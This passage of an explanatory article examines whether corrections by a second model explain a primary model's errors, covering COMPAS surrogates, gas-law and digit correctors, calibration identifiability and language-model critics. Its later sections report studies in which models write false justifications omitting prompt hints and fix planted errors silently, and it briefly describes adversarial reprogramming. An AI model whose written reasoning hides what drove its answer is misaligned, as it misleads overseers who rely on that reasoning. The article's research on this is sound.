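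A study with 75 people also tested these explanations, showing them to 44 people and withholding them from the other 31. With an explanation, people correctly judged whether a forecast would have a large error 84% of the time, and 75% found a change to the inputs that would prevent one. They agreed more strongly than the other group that they understood why the model makes large errors, but they didn't trust it more or become more willing to use it. The questions tested whether people could apply the ranges, but couldn't test whether the unusual values had caused the errors.

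### Surrogates that rely on other variables

A gradient is computed from the primary model itself, whereas a surrogate only has to match the model's outputs. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate can match those outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. A surrogate that always agreed with the primary model could replace it, so in practice a surrogate disagrees with it on some inputs. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the surrogate's explanations are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.

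Rudin's more important argument is that a surrogate can rely on variables that are only correlated with the ones the model uses, as seems to have happened with race in explanations of COMPAS. This can happen even when the surrogate and the model agree almost perfectly.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. After controlling for age, sex, number of previous offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

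Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS itself. They plotted the scores against age and looked at the lower edge of the plot, where many people have no criminal history. According to the formula in the company's guide, this edge should be straight, but it bends. They subtracted the bent line from the scores and trained several types of model to predict what was left, with and without race. For the most accurate type, adding race reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are accounted for, and acknowledge that outsiders can't verify this.

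The small improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.24 points for reasons that the other variables don't capture, adding group membership to the model would reduce the error by about the same amount, from 0.520 to 0.506. On the reconstructed age line, 0.24 points corresponds to about four years of age for someone under 33. Such a gap needn't come from race itself, because COMPAS also uses answers about work and education that the researchers didn't have. Their results support Rudin's general point that a race coefficient in a surrogate doesn't prove that the model uses race, but they give weaker support to any firm conclusion about COMPAS.

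They criticize ProPublica for using a linear term for age, but ProPublica's published table sorts people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Bands have a similar weakness. On the reconstructed line, the score falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, and a regression that treats everyone in that band alike can't represent the fall. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants, so the race coefficient could have absorbed part of it.

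Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, take this as a sign that COMPAS may well transform age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured. Northpointe also pointed out that when they tested whether the remainder still depended on age, they left in a related variable, age at first arrest. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of that variable alone and found none. Outsiders can't settle how many inputs the model has. The company, renamed equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the model has six, and rejects the widely repeated figure of 137. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the score for violent crime alone.

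The argument about the surrogate doesn't affect another of ProPublica's findings, which comes from counting COMPAS's errors in each group. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. Rudin and colleagues object that this comparison ignores differences in age and criminal history. Their objection matters for why the gap exists and whether it is unfair, but it doesn't change the error rates.

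Rudin's objection applies to correctors to varying degrees. An unconstrained input correction does not change any feature that a linear model ignores, but a realistic one may, as happened with x3. An output corrector can use any variable correlated with the residual, such as a suburban location in place of a garden in the house-price example. Rudin and Carlson also object that surrogates give developers two models to troubleshoot, which is true of correctors too.

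Rudin also warns against showing explanations only for the correct label, because those for wrong labels may look just as good. A corrector is designed to target the correct label, so the same concern applies. One could test this by training a second Tutor to turn the misclassified 0s into 6s. If its pictures were just as convincing, the neatness of the redrawn 0s would be weak evidence about the classifier.

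Surrogates can also explain a corrector. Sobieczky and Geiß (2021), in *Explainable AI by BAPC*, start with a readable primary model, such as a linear regression, and an opaque second model that predicts its residuals. To explain the correction for one case, they subtract the predicted residuals from the true values of nearby cases, fit the regression again, and compare the coefficients. For example, if the coefficient for floor area in a house-price model drops from 3,000 to 2,900, the corrector was in effect adding 100 per square metre for houses similar to the one being explained.

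They intend the method for small corrections and check that the difference between the two regressions stays close to what the corrector adds. But this explanation can use only the variables already in the regression. If the corrector adds 40,000 for a garden and the regression has no garden variable, the change has to show up in another coefficient, perhaps the one for floor area. An engineer might then look for a fault in how the model values floor area.

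## Can different corrections fix the same errors equally well?

The Tutor corrected the ideal gas law mainly by reducing the volume, which agrees with the known cause of the law's errors, the size of the particles. But the law computes pressure from the ratio of temperature to volume, so the Tutor could have produced the same pressures by raising the temperature instead. The pressures alone can't show which correction is right. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine a single value for it. Similarly, a cause of error is identifiable only if no other cause would fit the errors equally well.

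### Raising the temperature or reducing the volume

Take a gas with V = 15,000 and T = 600, and suppose the true pressure is 10% higher than nRT/V. If the particles' size causes the whole shortfall, the right correction divides the volume by 1.1, which is a cut of 1,364, and leaves the temperature alone. But, for small changes, any pair that satisfies

ΔT/600 − ΔV/15,000 = 0.1

repairs the prediction. The penalty on large corrections selects the smallest pair, and which pair is smallest depends on the units.

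| How the penalty measures a change | Change in T | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| In raw units | +60 | −2.4 |
| As a share of the current value | +30 | −750 |
| As a share of the variable's range in the data | +8 | −1,300 |
| True cause: the particles' size | 0 | −1,364 |

In raw units, one unit of temperature affects the pressure 25 times as much as one unit of volume, so the smallest correction changes the temperature 25 times as much. If someone recorded volume in thousands, writing 15 instead of 15,000, the smallest correction under the same penalty would raise the temperature by 0.04 and cut the volume by 1,499 of the old units. The correction would now suggest that the error came from the volume, even though the gas, the law and the error would be the same.

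It is unclear which row describes the Tutor. The loss that Biparva and colleagues print penalises the changes they add to V and T, in raw units. But their network ends in a tanh function, which keeps its outputs between −1 and 1, and they scale these outputs to the ranges in the data (13,550 to 88,492 for volume and 60 to 1,224 for temperature). They don't say whether the penalty applies before or after the scaling. Their plot shows mainly cuts in volume, which fits a penalty applied before the scaling much better than the printed loss. A tiny λ could also explain the plot, because the penalty would then have little effect, and the scaling makes it easy for the network to produce large changes in volume.

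If the penalty came before the scaling, the Tutor's correction was close to the true cause partly because of which volumes the experimenters chose to simulate. If the volumes had only gone up to 20,000, the same rule would have selected about +57 for the temperature and −70 for the volume.

One correction can also fit several causes. If someone had set the constant R about 9% too low, the predicted pressure would again be too low, and the same 1,364 cut in volume would correct it. A second measurement at a volume of 30,000 would help distinguish the causes, because the wrong constant would need a cut of 2,727, while particles that take up a fixed amount of room would still need 1,364. This comparison works because each cause requires a specific cut at each volume, but a Tutor that can apply a different cut at every volume can fit both patterns.

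### A wrong parameter or a missing effect

Statisticians have worked on this choice, between a wrong number in a model and an effect that the model leaves out, since at least 2001. In that year Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to fit a scientific computer model to measurements while admitting that the model is imperfect. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) gives their equation, which in simplified notation is

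z(x) = y(x, θ) + δ(x) + e

Here z is the measurement, y is the computer model's output, θ stands for its unknown physical parameters, and e is measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the model error that remains even when θ has its true value. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented δ by a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over curves) centred on zero.

The discrepancy δ resembles an output corrector, except that Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate it together with the model's parameters θ, and many combinations of the two fit even perfect data. An output corrector works on a frozen model, so with perfect data only one correction fits. That correction still doesn't establish what caused the errors, because the frozen value of θ may itself be wrong.

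O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The computer model predicts that the work will be βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort without friction. The true value of β is 0.65. Real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the frictionless output of 0.65x as effort increases.

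Suppose an analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line through the origin. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β is 0.562, give or take 0.029. With 91 measurements it is 0.571, give or take 0.012, and with unlimited data it settles at 0.565. More data therefore make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. That value also depends on the range of efforts measured: unlimited data give 0.605 for efforts up to 2, and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6.

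Once a discrepancy is added, the data can be fitted perfectly with any value of β. The table shows two ways to split the machine's real output.

| Effort | Real output | Discrepancy if β = 0.65 | Discrepancy if β = 0.565 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | +0.054 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | +0.052 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.093 |
| 6 | 3.000 | −0.900 | −0.390 |

Both splits add up to the real output at every effort. The discrepancies are smaller overall with the wrong value of β, so an analyst who assumes that the discrepancy is probably small will lean towards that value. The Tutor's penalty favours small corrections in the same way.

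When O'Hagan added a Gaussian process centred on zero, the estimate of β became much less certain and still missed the true value, and more data did not reduce the uncertainty. More data did improve predictions at an effort of 1.5, which is inside the range of the data, but not at 6, which is outside it. A corrected model can therefore predict very well in familiar conditions even if its parameter estimates are wrong.

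Knowledge about friction helped. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort, start flat, and be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), who studied the same example at length, report that they recovered the true parameter only with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. With perfect data, requiring a flat start would be enough to recover it. The discrepancy starts flat if β is 0.65, but initially rises by 0.085 per unit of effort if β is 0.565. The measurements can't supply this requirement, which comes from knowing that friction losses are almost zero when the machine is barely working.

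*Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) notes that commentators raised this problem in the discussion of the 2001 paper. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve it. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, the assumptions about the discrepancy can influence the estimated parameters no matter how much data there is.

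### Constraints that make the answer unique

Later methods add a rule that picks one split between θ and δ. A popular rule is *orthogonality*, which forbids the discrepancy from doing anything that a change in the parameters could have done. For one parameter and evenly spread data, the condition is

∫ δ(x) · ∂y/∂θ dx = 0

In *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes*, Kuppa, Panesi and colleagues (2026) consider this a particularly appealing way to separate a model from its discrepancy. The model then makes sensible predictions without the correction, which matters most where there are no data to correct it with.

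But a unique answer can still be wrong. In the machine example, ∂y/∂β is x, so the condition becomes ∫ x·δ(x) dx = 0. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the only β that satisfies it is 0.565, the same wrong value that the straight line gave. Friction reduces the output partly as a lower β would, and orthogonality attributes that part to β because it assigns as much of the output as possible to the model. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) similarly warns that a method that avoids the ambiguity by changing which parameter value it aims to estimate can target a value very different from the physical one.

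The same ambiguity appears when engineers add a neural network to equations from physics and train both together. *Orthogonal projection-based regularization for efficient model augmentation* (Györök, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the next state of a system is a fixed multiple of the current one. If the true multiple is 0.9, the physical model could supply all of it, or it could supply 0.2 and the network 0.7. Every split that adds up to 0.9 predicts equally well, but in most of them the physical parameter loses its meaning.

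Their remedy, which builds on *Physics-Guided Neural Networks for Feedforward Control* (2022), is to train on

prediction error + λ‖Πg‖²

where g lists the network's outputs on the training data and Π keeps only the part that the physical model could have produced with other parameters. In the example, the penalty disappears only when the network supplies nothing and the physical model supplies the full 0.9. Györök and colleagues find that a small λ is enough and that its exact value matters little.

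*Bayesian Calibration of Effective Material Parameters in Electric Machine Stators* (2026) uses a similar constraint so that the discrepancy term accounts only for what the model can't.

Schoukens worked on both this method and the Tutor, and Biparva and colleagues suggest a form of orthogonality between Tutor and Pupil as future work. Orthogonality might stop a Tutor from duplicating what the Pupil already does, but it wouldn't settle the choice between temperature and volume, since both changes have the same effect on the pressure.

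Kuppa and colleagues put the correction inside the model instead of adding it to the output. In earlier work of this kind, modellers insert a correction into a component they know is approximate, which lets them trace errors to that component. This is closer to a causal explanation than an output correction is, but the modellers' knowledge has already narrowed down the possible sources of error. Kuppa and colleagues found that they still needed orthogonality constraints to separate the inserted correction from the model's parameters.

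Measuring a second output can help more than a mathematical constraint, because it brings in new evidence. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* cites work showing that parameters become easier to identify when the analysis considers several of a computer model's outputs together. In the gas experiment, Biparva and colleagues define temperature by the particles' average kinetic energy, so they could have required the Tutor's altered inputs to predict that energy as well as the pressure. Raising the temperature from 600 to 660 would then correct the predicted pressure but make the energy 10% too high, and only the cut in volume would get both right.

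Knowing the discrepancy in advance would also remove the confusion. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes a test on simulated data in which the method recovered the physical parameters stably when given the true discrepancy. But someone who wants to explain a model's errors is still trying to find the discrepancy.

### What the corrector already knows

Even if only one correction fits, its success may come from what the second model has learned about the task. A Pupil might, absurdly, report the volume of a gas as its pressure. A flexible enough Tutor could correct this by working out the true pressure and substituting it. The corrected answer would always be right, though the Pupil contributed nothing to it. The corrections would be very large, which is why the penalty on their size matters. But high accuracy after correction is not by itself evidence that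 the Tutor has learned anything about the Pupil.

The digit experiment is less extreme but raises the same question, because the Tutor has to infer from the image's code what to draw. Some of the improvement might not depend on recognising the digit, since straightening or centring it could help the classifier whatever the digit is. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recognition.

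It does rule out one possibility, that the Tutor adds the same helpful pattern to every image. The logistic regression gives digit c the score w_c·x + b_c. Adding a fixed pattern p to the image changes this to

w_c·(x + p) + b_c = w_c·x + (b_c + w_c·p)

The pattern changed only the constant for each digit, and training had already tuned those constants. The Tutor's changes must therefore depend on the image.

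A simple control would be a network of the same size, trained on the same 32 numbers to name the digit directly. Its accuracy would show how much the Tutor could achieve by recognition alone. If the network also reaches about 98.5%, the corrected system's accuracy requires the logistic regression only to read a clearly drawn digit. If it reaches only 94%, say, the Pupil must be contributing something that the Tutor lacks. A second comparison would test whether this network and the Tutor-Pupil system fail on the same images. Biparva and colleagues report neither comparison.

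A Tutor that recognises digits well could produce the same rise in accuracy with almost any Pupil that can read neat handwriting, so the rise by itself isn't evidence that the Tutor's corrections explain the Pupil's errors. A correction can still have value as an explanation when the Tutor knows the right answer, since a counterfactual search also starts from the desired answer.

### Making a frozen network do another task

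If the primary model is a deep network, a correction might also succeed by putting the network to a new use. The precedent is *adversarial reprogramming*, which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein described in 2018. They got networks trained to classify photographs to classify handwritten digits, a task the networks hadn't been trained for, without changing their weights. They placed a small image of each digit in the middle of a large learned pattern and assigned each digit to one of the network's existing labels, so that the label for a kind of fish, for instance, could stand for a 0.

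The pattern was the same for every digit, so it couldn't have told the digits apart. The frozen network did that, using features it had learned from photographs. With the logistic regression, by contrast, a fixed pattern can achieve almost nothing, and the Tutor has to tell the inputs apart.

Reprogramming shows that changing a frozen network's input can make its answer right without repairing the process that would have made it wrong. Reprogramming is a deliberate attack, and its changes need not be small, so a Tutor that makes slight corrections is much more modest. Even so, if a Tutor corrected a deep network's mistake about a bird, the altered image might lead the network to the right label through a feature that played no part in the mistake.

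### Checks on a correction

Several experiments could show whether a correction carries information specific to the primary model. Researchers have run parts of them, mostly on other kinds of second model, and the rest are still proposals.

| Check | Result that would weaken the explanation | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Train the corrector on a different primary model | The corrections stay the same | Not reported for the Tutor; Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues made similar comparisons for error predictors |
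| Train a classifier on the corrector's inputs | It does as well as the corrected model | Not reported for the Tutor |
| Limit what the corrector can do | Only a very flexible corrector works | Not reported for the Tutor; Mojgani and colleagues allowed only a few terms in an equation |
| Retrain from other random starting points | The corrections differ | Biparva and colleagues repeated the box experiment but compared only scores |
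| Predict new errors from the correction | The predictions fail | Not reported for the Tutor; Rezaei and colleagues tested their error descriptions on new images |

For the gas law, the most informative replacement would be a Pupil that already allows for the particles' size, such as the van der Waals equation with a suitable b. If size caused the errors, a new Tutor should have little left to correct. For the digits, one could replace logistic regression with a small convolutional network, which takes account of how pixels are arranged, and compare the corrections on images that both classifiers get wrong. Identical corrections would show that the redrawn images contain nothing specific to logistic regression, but they wouldn't prove the explanation false, since two models can share a fault.

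Limiting the corrector can make a vague explanation testable. The gas Tutor could be a single number instead of a network, applying the same cut in volume to all 120 data points. A rival Tutor could apply a single rise in temperature. At T = 600, a rise of 60 adds 10% to the pressure at any volume, but the real shortfall nearly vanishes in large containers, so the temperature correction should fit badly. The data can therefore distinguish between two explanations that a flexible Tutor could use interchangeably. For digits, a Tutor that could only slide the image a few pixels would test whether poor centring causes many of the errors.

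The box experiment shows why retraining matters. Biparva and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation six times, for 30 training runs in all. With the Tutor, test accuracy averaged 97.05% with a standard deviation of 5.32 points, about twice the variation of the box alone. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, at least one run must have scored below 90% to produce that spread. So some Tutors did much worse than others on the same problem, and their corrections presumably differed too. The paper reports no repeated runs for the gas or the digits.

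Agreement between runs would be reassuring but not conclusive. With a penalty in raw units, every well-trained gas Tutor would raise the temperature by about 60, but that would not correct the real cause of the error. Repeating the training with a different penalty, or with the volume in different units, would be a stricter test.

The last check is to work out what else the explanation implies. Biparva and colleagues attribute the cuts in volume to the walls. In a square container of width L, the centre of a particle of radius r can travel only L − 2r between opposite walls, so the particle hits them L/(L − 2r) times as often as a point would. The ideal gas law gives the same increase in pressure if the volume falls from L² to L² − 2rL, so the cut should be 2rL. Between volumes of 15,000 and 60,000, L doubles, so the cut should double too.

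The Tutor's cuts follow the opposite trend and are largest in small containers. Their size doesn't follow from the wall effect, although that effect is real and, as Biparva and colleagues say, matters more in small containers as a share of the volume. The penalty on large changes may be shrinking the cuts in large containers. Rerunning the experiment with a much smaller λ would test this, since those cuts should grow if the penalty is responsible.

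## Does correcting a language model's written reasoning show why it erred?

When a primary language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a second model can correct sentences instead of pixels or pressures. The text looks like a record of how the primary model reached its answer, so if the second model finds a mistaken line, a reader will naturally conclude that this line caused the wrong answer.

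In one problem from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. A model might write that she uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs, has 10 left and earns $20. A second model could correct the 6 to a 7, which leaves 9 eggs and $18. This correction shows which step is wrong and how to fix it, but not whether the first model answered $20 because of that step.

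### How critics and repair models learn

A *critic* is a second model that points out mistakes in another model's writing, and a *repair model* rewrites the faulty part. Developers train them on examples that contain an attempt, a marked error and a corrected version, so that they learn to produce the mark, the correction or both from the attempt. Saunders and colleagues trained critics to find flaws in summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues trained one for code in 2024, partly on bugs that people inserted on purpose.

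Real errors with matching corrections are scarce because people mostly publish finished work, so Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) created artificial ones in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a compiler can check. They took 39,492 correct proofs and produced about 260,000 broken versions. In some, they swapped a theorem or proof command for a similar one. In others, they removed lines and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, fill them in. They kept only the versions the compiler rejected. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short explanation of each failure and suggested a fix. For the swaps, its instructions included both the original theorem or command and its substitute.

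These explanations describe why a proof fails, not why its author wrote it that way, so a model trained on them learns to diagnose only the proof. In more than 80% of the broken proofs, a program had created the error by replacing one name with another, so there was no author's mistake to explain. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the faulty lines in the rest, but the prompt asked it only why the proof failed and how to correct it.

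Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read a broken proof with the compiler's message and write an explanation, a suggested fix and a corrected proof. Given one attempt at each of 1,835 broken proofs, the model repaired 1.1% before training and 27.4% after. A version trained to write only the corrected proof repaired 31.2%. Two larger models also did better without explanations, by 2 and 5 percentage points, so the explanation probably isn't how the models find the repair.

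The explanations did help another model, DeepSeek, which repaired 4% of the failures with explanations from the untrained Qwen and 29% with explanations from the trained one. Wang and colleagues call this a small demonstration and say that the pair did better than either model alone. But they don't report DeepSeek's success rate without any explanation, so bad explanations from the untrained model may account for part of the difference. The version of Qwen trained only for repair also did slightly better than the pair. And an explanation can help by giving away the answer, as in the training examples with a swapped theorem, where the suggested fix names the theorem to put back.

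Wang and colleagues had also tried to collect real failures by passing one model's unsuccessful proofs to a stronger model. The stronger model usually wrote a different proof. Even when such a proof is correct, it doesn't show which step of the original was wrong.

### Finding a mistake and mending it

Finding a mistake and correcting it turned out to be quite different abilities. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. Human annotators marked the first mistaken step for four of the puzzles, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did so for the fifth. Tyen and colleagues then asked five language models to find that step. The best, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported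 that there was none, in only 52.87% of the solutions.

PaLM 2 was better at correcting mistakes when it knew where they were. Tyen and colleagues deleted everything from the step marked as a mistake onwards, gave PaLM 2 up to eight tries to write a different step, and let it continue from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected between 5% and 22%.

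The marked location was useful, but restarting at a random step also worked surprisingly often. In the object-tracking puzzle, where solutions had about five steps, restarting at the marked step fixed 44% of the wrong answers, and restarting at a random step fixed 20%. Choosing the marked step by chance would account for only about 8 of those 20 percentage points. Most of the rest probably comes from restarting before the mistake, which makes the model rewrite the mistaken step too. A correct answer after a restart therefore doesn't prove that the first rewritten step was the faulty one.

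Tyen and colleagues also trained a second model, a smaller version of PaLM 2, to find the mistakes. They tested it on each of five puzzles after training it on the other four. It did better than the large PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%. In their simulations, such a model generally had to be right 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers it fixed exceeded the share of right answers it spoiled.

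Later models have narrowed the gap between finding errors and correcting them. Developers now train many models to reason at length, and these models often stop to revise what they have written. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on the mistakes that Tyen and colleagues had collected. It located about 52% of them, close to GPT-4's result, though it is almost certainly far smaller. The comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differed. When Phan and colleagues planted an arithmetic error in Qwen3-4B's own reasoning, the model explicitly corrected it in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of problems in the harder MATH500 set.

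### Who appears to have made the error

Models without this training often leave a mistake in place even when they are able to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed this by giving 14 open models the same wrong statement in two places. In one condition the statement was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it. One of the simplest examples says that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

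1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. It averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training.

A correction doesn't reliably show what the primary model was unable to do. If a critic changes 3 + 4 = 6 to 3 + 4 = 7, a reader may conclude that the primary model can't add. But the model might well have made the same correction if someone else had written the incorrect sum.

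Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several collections of example conversations used to train ordinary models, the typical reply contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. These results are good evidence about why a model fails to correct an error already in the text, but they can't show why models make errors, because Tsui supplied the errors in these experiments.

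The result was much weaker for the models' own mistakes. When Tsui presented these as a user's mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and not used it, and this comparison doesn't show which. The 64.5% figure is therefore not the share of its own errors that a model could have corrected.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

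Phan and colleagues found that a model can also avoid the consequences of an error without correcting it in its reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and three models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution and stopped just after an arithmetic error. Each model continued the reasoning to its end and then wrote a final answer.

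Given the ducks problem with 3 + 4 = 6, the largest R1 model used the 6 in its reasoning and concluded that Janet earns $20. Its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave $18, with no mention of a mistake. On GSM8K, the three R1 models, from smallest to largest, reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in 55%, 77% and 74% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. On MATH500, they silently recovered in 41% to 58% of cases.

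A critic reading the ducks solution would rightly mark 3 + 4 = 6 as wrong, although the model's final answer is right. If another run contained the same line and ended at $20, the critic would mark it the same way. Because the mark is the same whether or not the step led to the answer, it can't be evidence that the step did.

The models could have remembered the answers, since GSM8K is public. Phan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 write new versions of the problems with different numbers and settings, and the R1 models still recovered in 69% to 72% of cases. The models could also have ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. When Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving only the faulty reasoning, recovery on GSM8K fell but was still between 41% and 67%.

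These checks make memory an unlikely explanation and show that the models can use the faulty text. They don't show that the models detect the error, although Phan and colleagues interpret the result that way. The numbers 3 and 4 are still in the text, so a model that adds them again while writing its final answer will get 7 whether or not it detected that the 6 was wrong. Phan and colleagues' other evidence for detection comes from the models' activations.

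Recovery was rare in runs without a planted error, at most 1.9% of which combined wrong reasoning with a right answer. This figure is low partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. The smallest R1 model reasoned to a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and about 11% of those runs still ended in the right answer. So natural errors in reasoning usually go with wrong answers. We would expect this if the written steps produce the answer, but also if the model misreads the question and that causes both errors.

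Counts published by Tyen and colleagues show that a model's answer can be right when its reasoning is wrong, even if no one has planted errors in the reasoning. PaLM 2 answered 45 of 300 logic puzzles correctly, but 294 of its solutions contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came with faulty reasoning. The arithmetic puzzles show the reverse, with 255 wrong answers but only 238 solutions with a marked mistake, so at least 17 wrong answers had no marked mistake. Some of these may be annotators' oversights or answers in the wrong format. For any others, a critic could search the reasoning and find no faulty step.

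### How faithful is written reasoning?

The wider evidence on faithfulness is also mixed. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers added hints to a model's prompt. The written reasoning sometimes did not mention the hints, and when the hints were wrong, models sometimes wrote elaborate but false justifications for the answers. One study found evidence that larger models rely less on their written steps than smaller ones do. More recent work suggests that reasoning can become more faithful on harder tasks.

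A plausible reason is that a model can often solve an easy problem without writing anything down, so the text makes little difference to the answer. On a harder problem, it may need to read back intermediate results. The experiments by Phan and colleagues fit this pattern: all three R1 models recovered silently less often on MATH500 than on GSM8K, which has easier problems. If this explanation is right, correcting a written step is better evidence about the cause of an error in a long calculation than in a sum like 3 + 4. But how much a model depends on its text can vary from one step to the next, so it is better to measure that dependence at the step in question.

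### Changing one step and running the model again

The direct way to measure how a written mistake affects a model's answer is to correct that step, let the model continue and see whether the answer changes. Suppose we run a model 100 times from just after "3 + 4 = 6", and it answers $20 in 30 runs. We then change the 6 to a 7 and run it another 100 times, and it answers $20 in only 2. The wrong sum raised the chance of answering $20 by 28 percentage points. We need the runs with the original step because a model that samples its words at random may give a different answer even when the step stays the same.

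The restarts by Tyen and colleagues are an early version of this test, with random steps as the comparison. Rerunning a model many times for every step is expensive, however, and Wei and colleagues propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It deletes a step and keeps the rest of the text as it was. The model then processes this text without writing anything new, and AttriCoT records how probable each later step has become. With one deletion per step, it fits an equation for every later step t:

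average log probability of step t = c + β₁·I₁ + β₂·I₂ + …

Each I is 1 if that earlier step is present and 0 if it is missing. The β for an earlier step is its estimated influence on step t. If deleting a step lowers the average log probability per word from −0.2 to −1.2, the typical probability of each word falls from about 82% to 30%, and the deleted step gets a β of 1. (The method actually works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

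To test the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the steps that each method ranked highest and measured how much less probable the later text became. On GSM8K, using one of the R1 models, AttriCoT's ranking scored 231. Rankings from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was asked to read the text and rank the steps, scored at most 136. The test favours AttriCoT, because it measures nearly the same thing that AttriCoT estimates. Still, the gap suggests that a second model is bad at identifying which steps the primary model relied on by reading its reasoning, and a critic works in much the same way.

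Deleting a wrong step can hide its influence on the answer. If we delete "3 + 4 = 6" from the ducks solution, the next line still says that 16 − 6 = 10. The model can read the 10 from there and go on to $20, so the deleted step appears to have little direct influence, although the error began with it. To find where the error started, we would have to trace the scores back from the answer to the 10, and from the 10 to the 6. Correcting the step and letting the model rewrite the later lines avoids this problem.

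### Errors that lead to other errors

A long task can contain many errors, and some may cause others. This is common in systems of *agents*, language models that plan, search and use software tools, sometimes in teams. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) try to work out which types of error lead to which. They start with records of agents' work in which annotators have marked the errors. They draw an arrow from error type A to error type B if A usually comes before B and B is more common in records that contain A.

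An arrow drawn this way shows only that the errors tend to go together, so Hou and colleagues test many of the arrows by repair. A language model rewrites the step that contains A, and the agents' reasoning continues from the new version. A second language model checks that A has gone, and a third judges whether B still occurs. The estimated effect of A on B is

Δ = average of (B present originally − B present after the repair)

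where "present" counts as 1 and "absent" as 0. B was present in all of the original records used for this test, so Δ is simply the share of repaired runs in which B disappeared. In one benchmark, repairing formatting errors reduced later failures to keep track of context. An engineer who sees both kinds of failure in a record might reasonably repair the formatting first.

This is closer to evidence of a cause than a critic's mark is, because the repair changes something and the later error goes away. But the formula compares the repaired run with the original run, not with a fresh, unrepaired run. If B would have disappeared from 20% of reruns without the repair, only about 10 points of a 30% Δ are due to the repair. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the judges can be wrong and that some arrows rest on few records.

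They also replay the original outputs of the agents' tools after every repair. This isolates the effect that passes through the agents' reasoning, but it can make the rerun unrealistic. If the repair corrects a search query, the agents still receive the results of the old query, so the test would miss any benefit from better results.

Hou and colleagues also used the arrows, including some they had not confirmed by repair, to help language models find errors in the records. GPT-OSS-120B's score on one benchmark rose from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100 with the arrows, but the graph of arrows had been built from the same records it was tested on. When they built the graph from 80% of the records and tested it on the rest, GPT-OSS-120B gained only 2.4 points on that benchmark, while another model gained 8.4. The graph seems to help models find errors, which is useful whether or not each arrow represents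 a cause.

### Planted errors and a model's own

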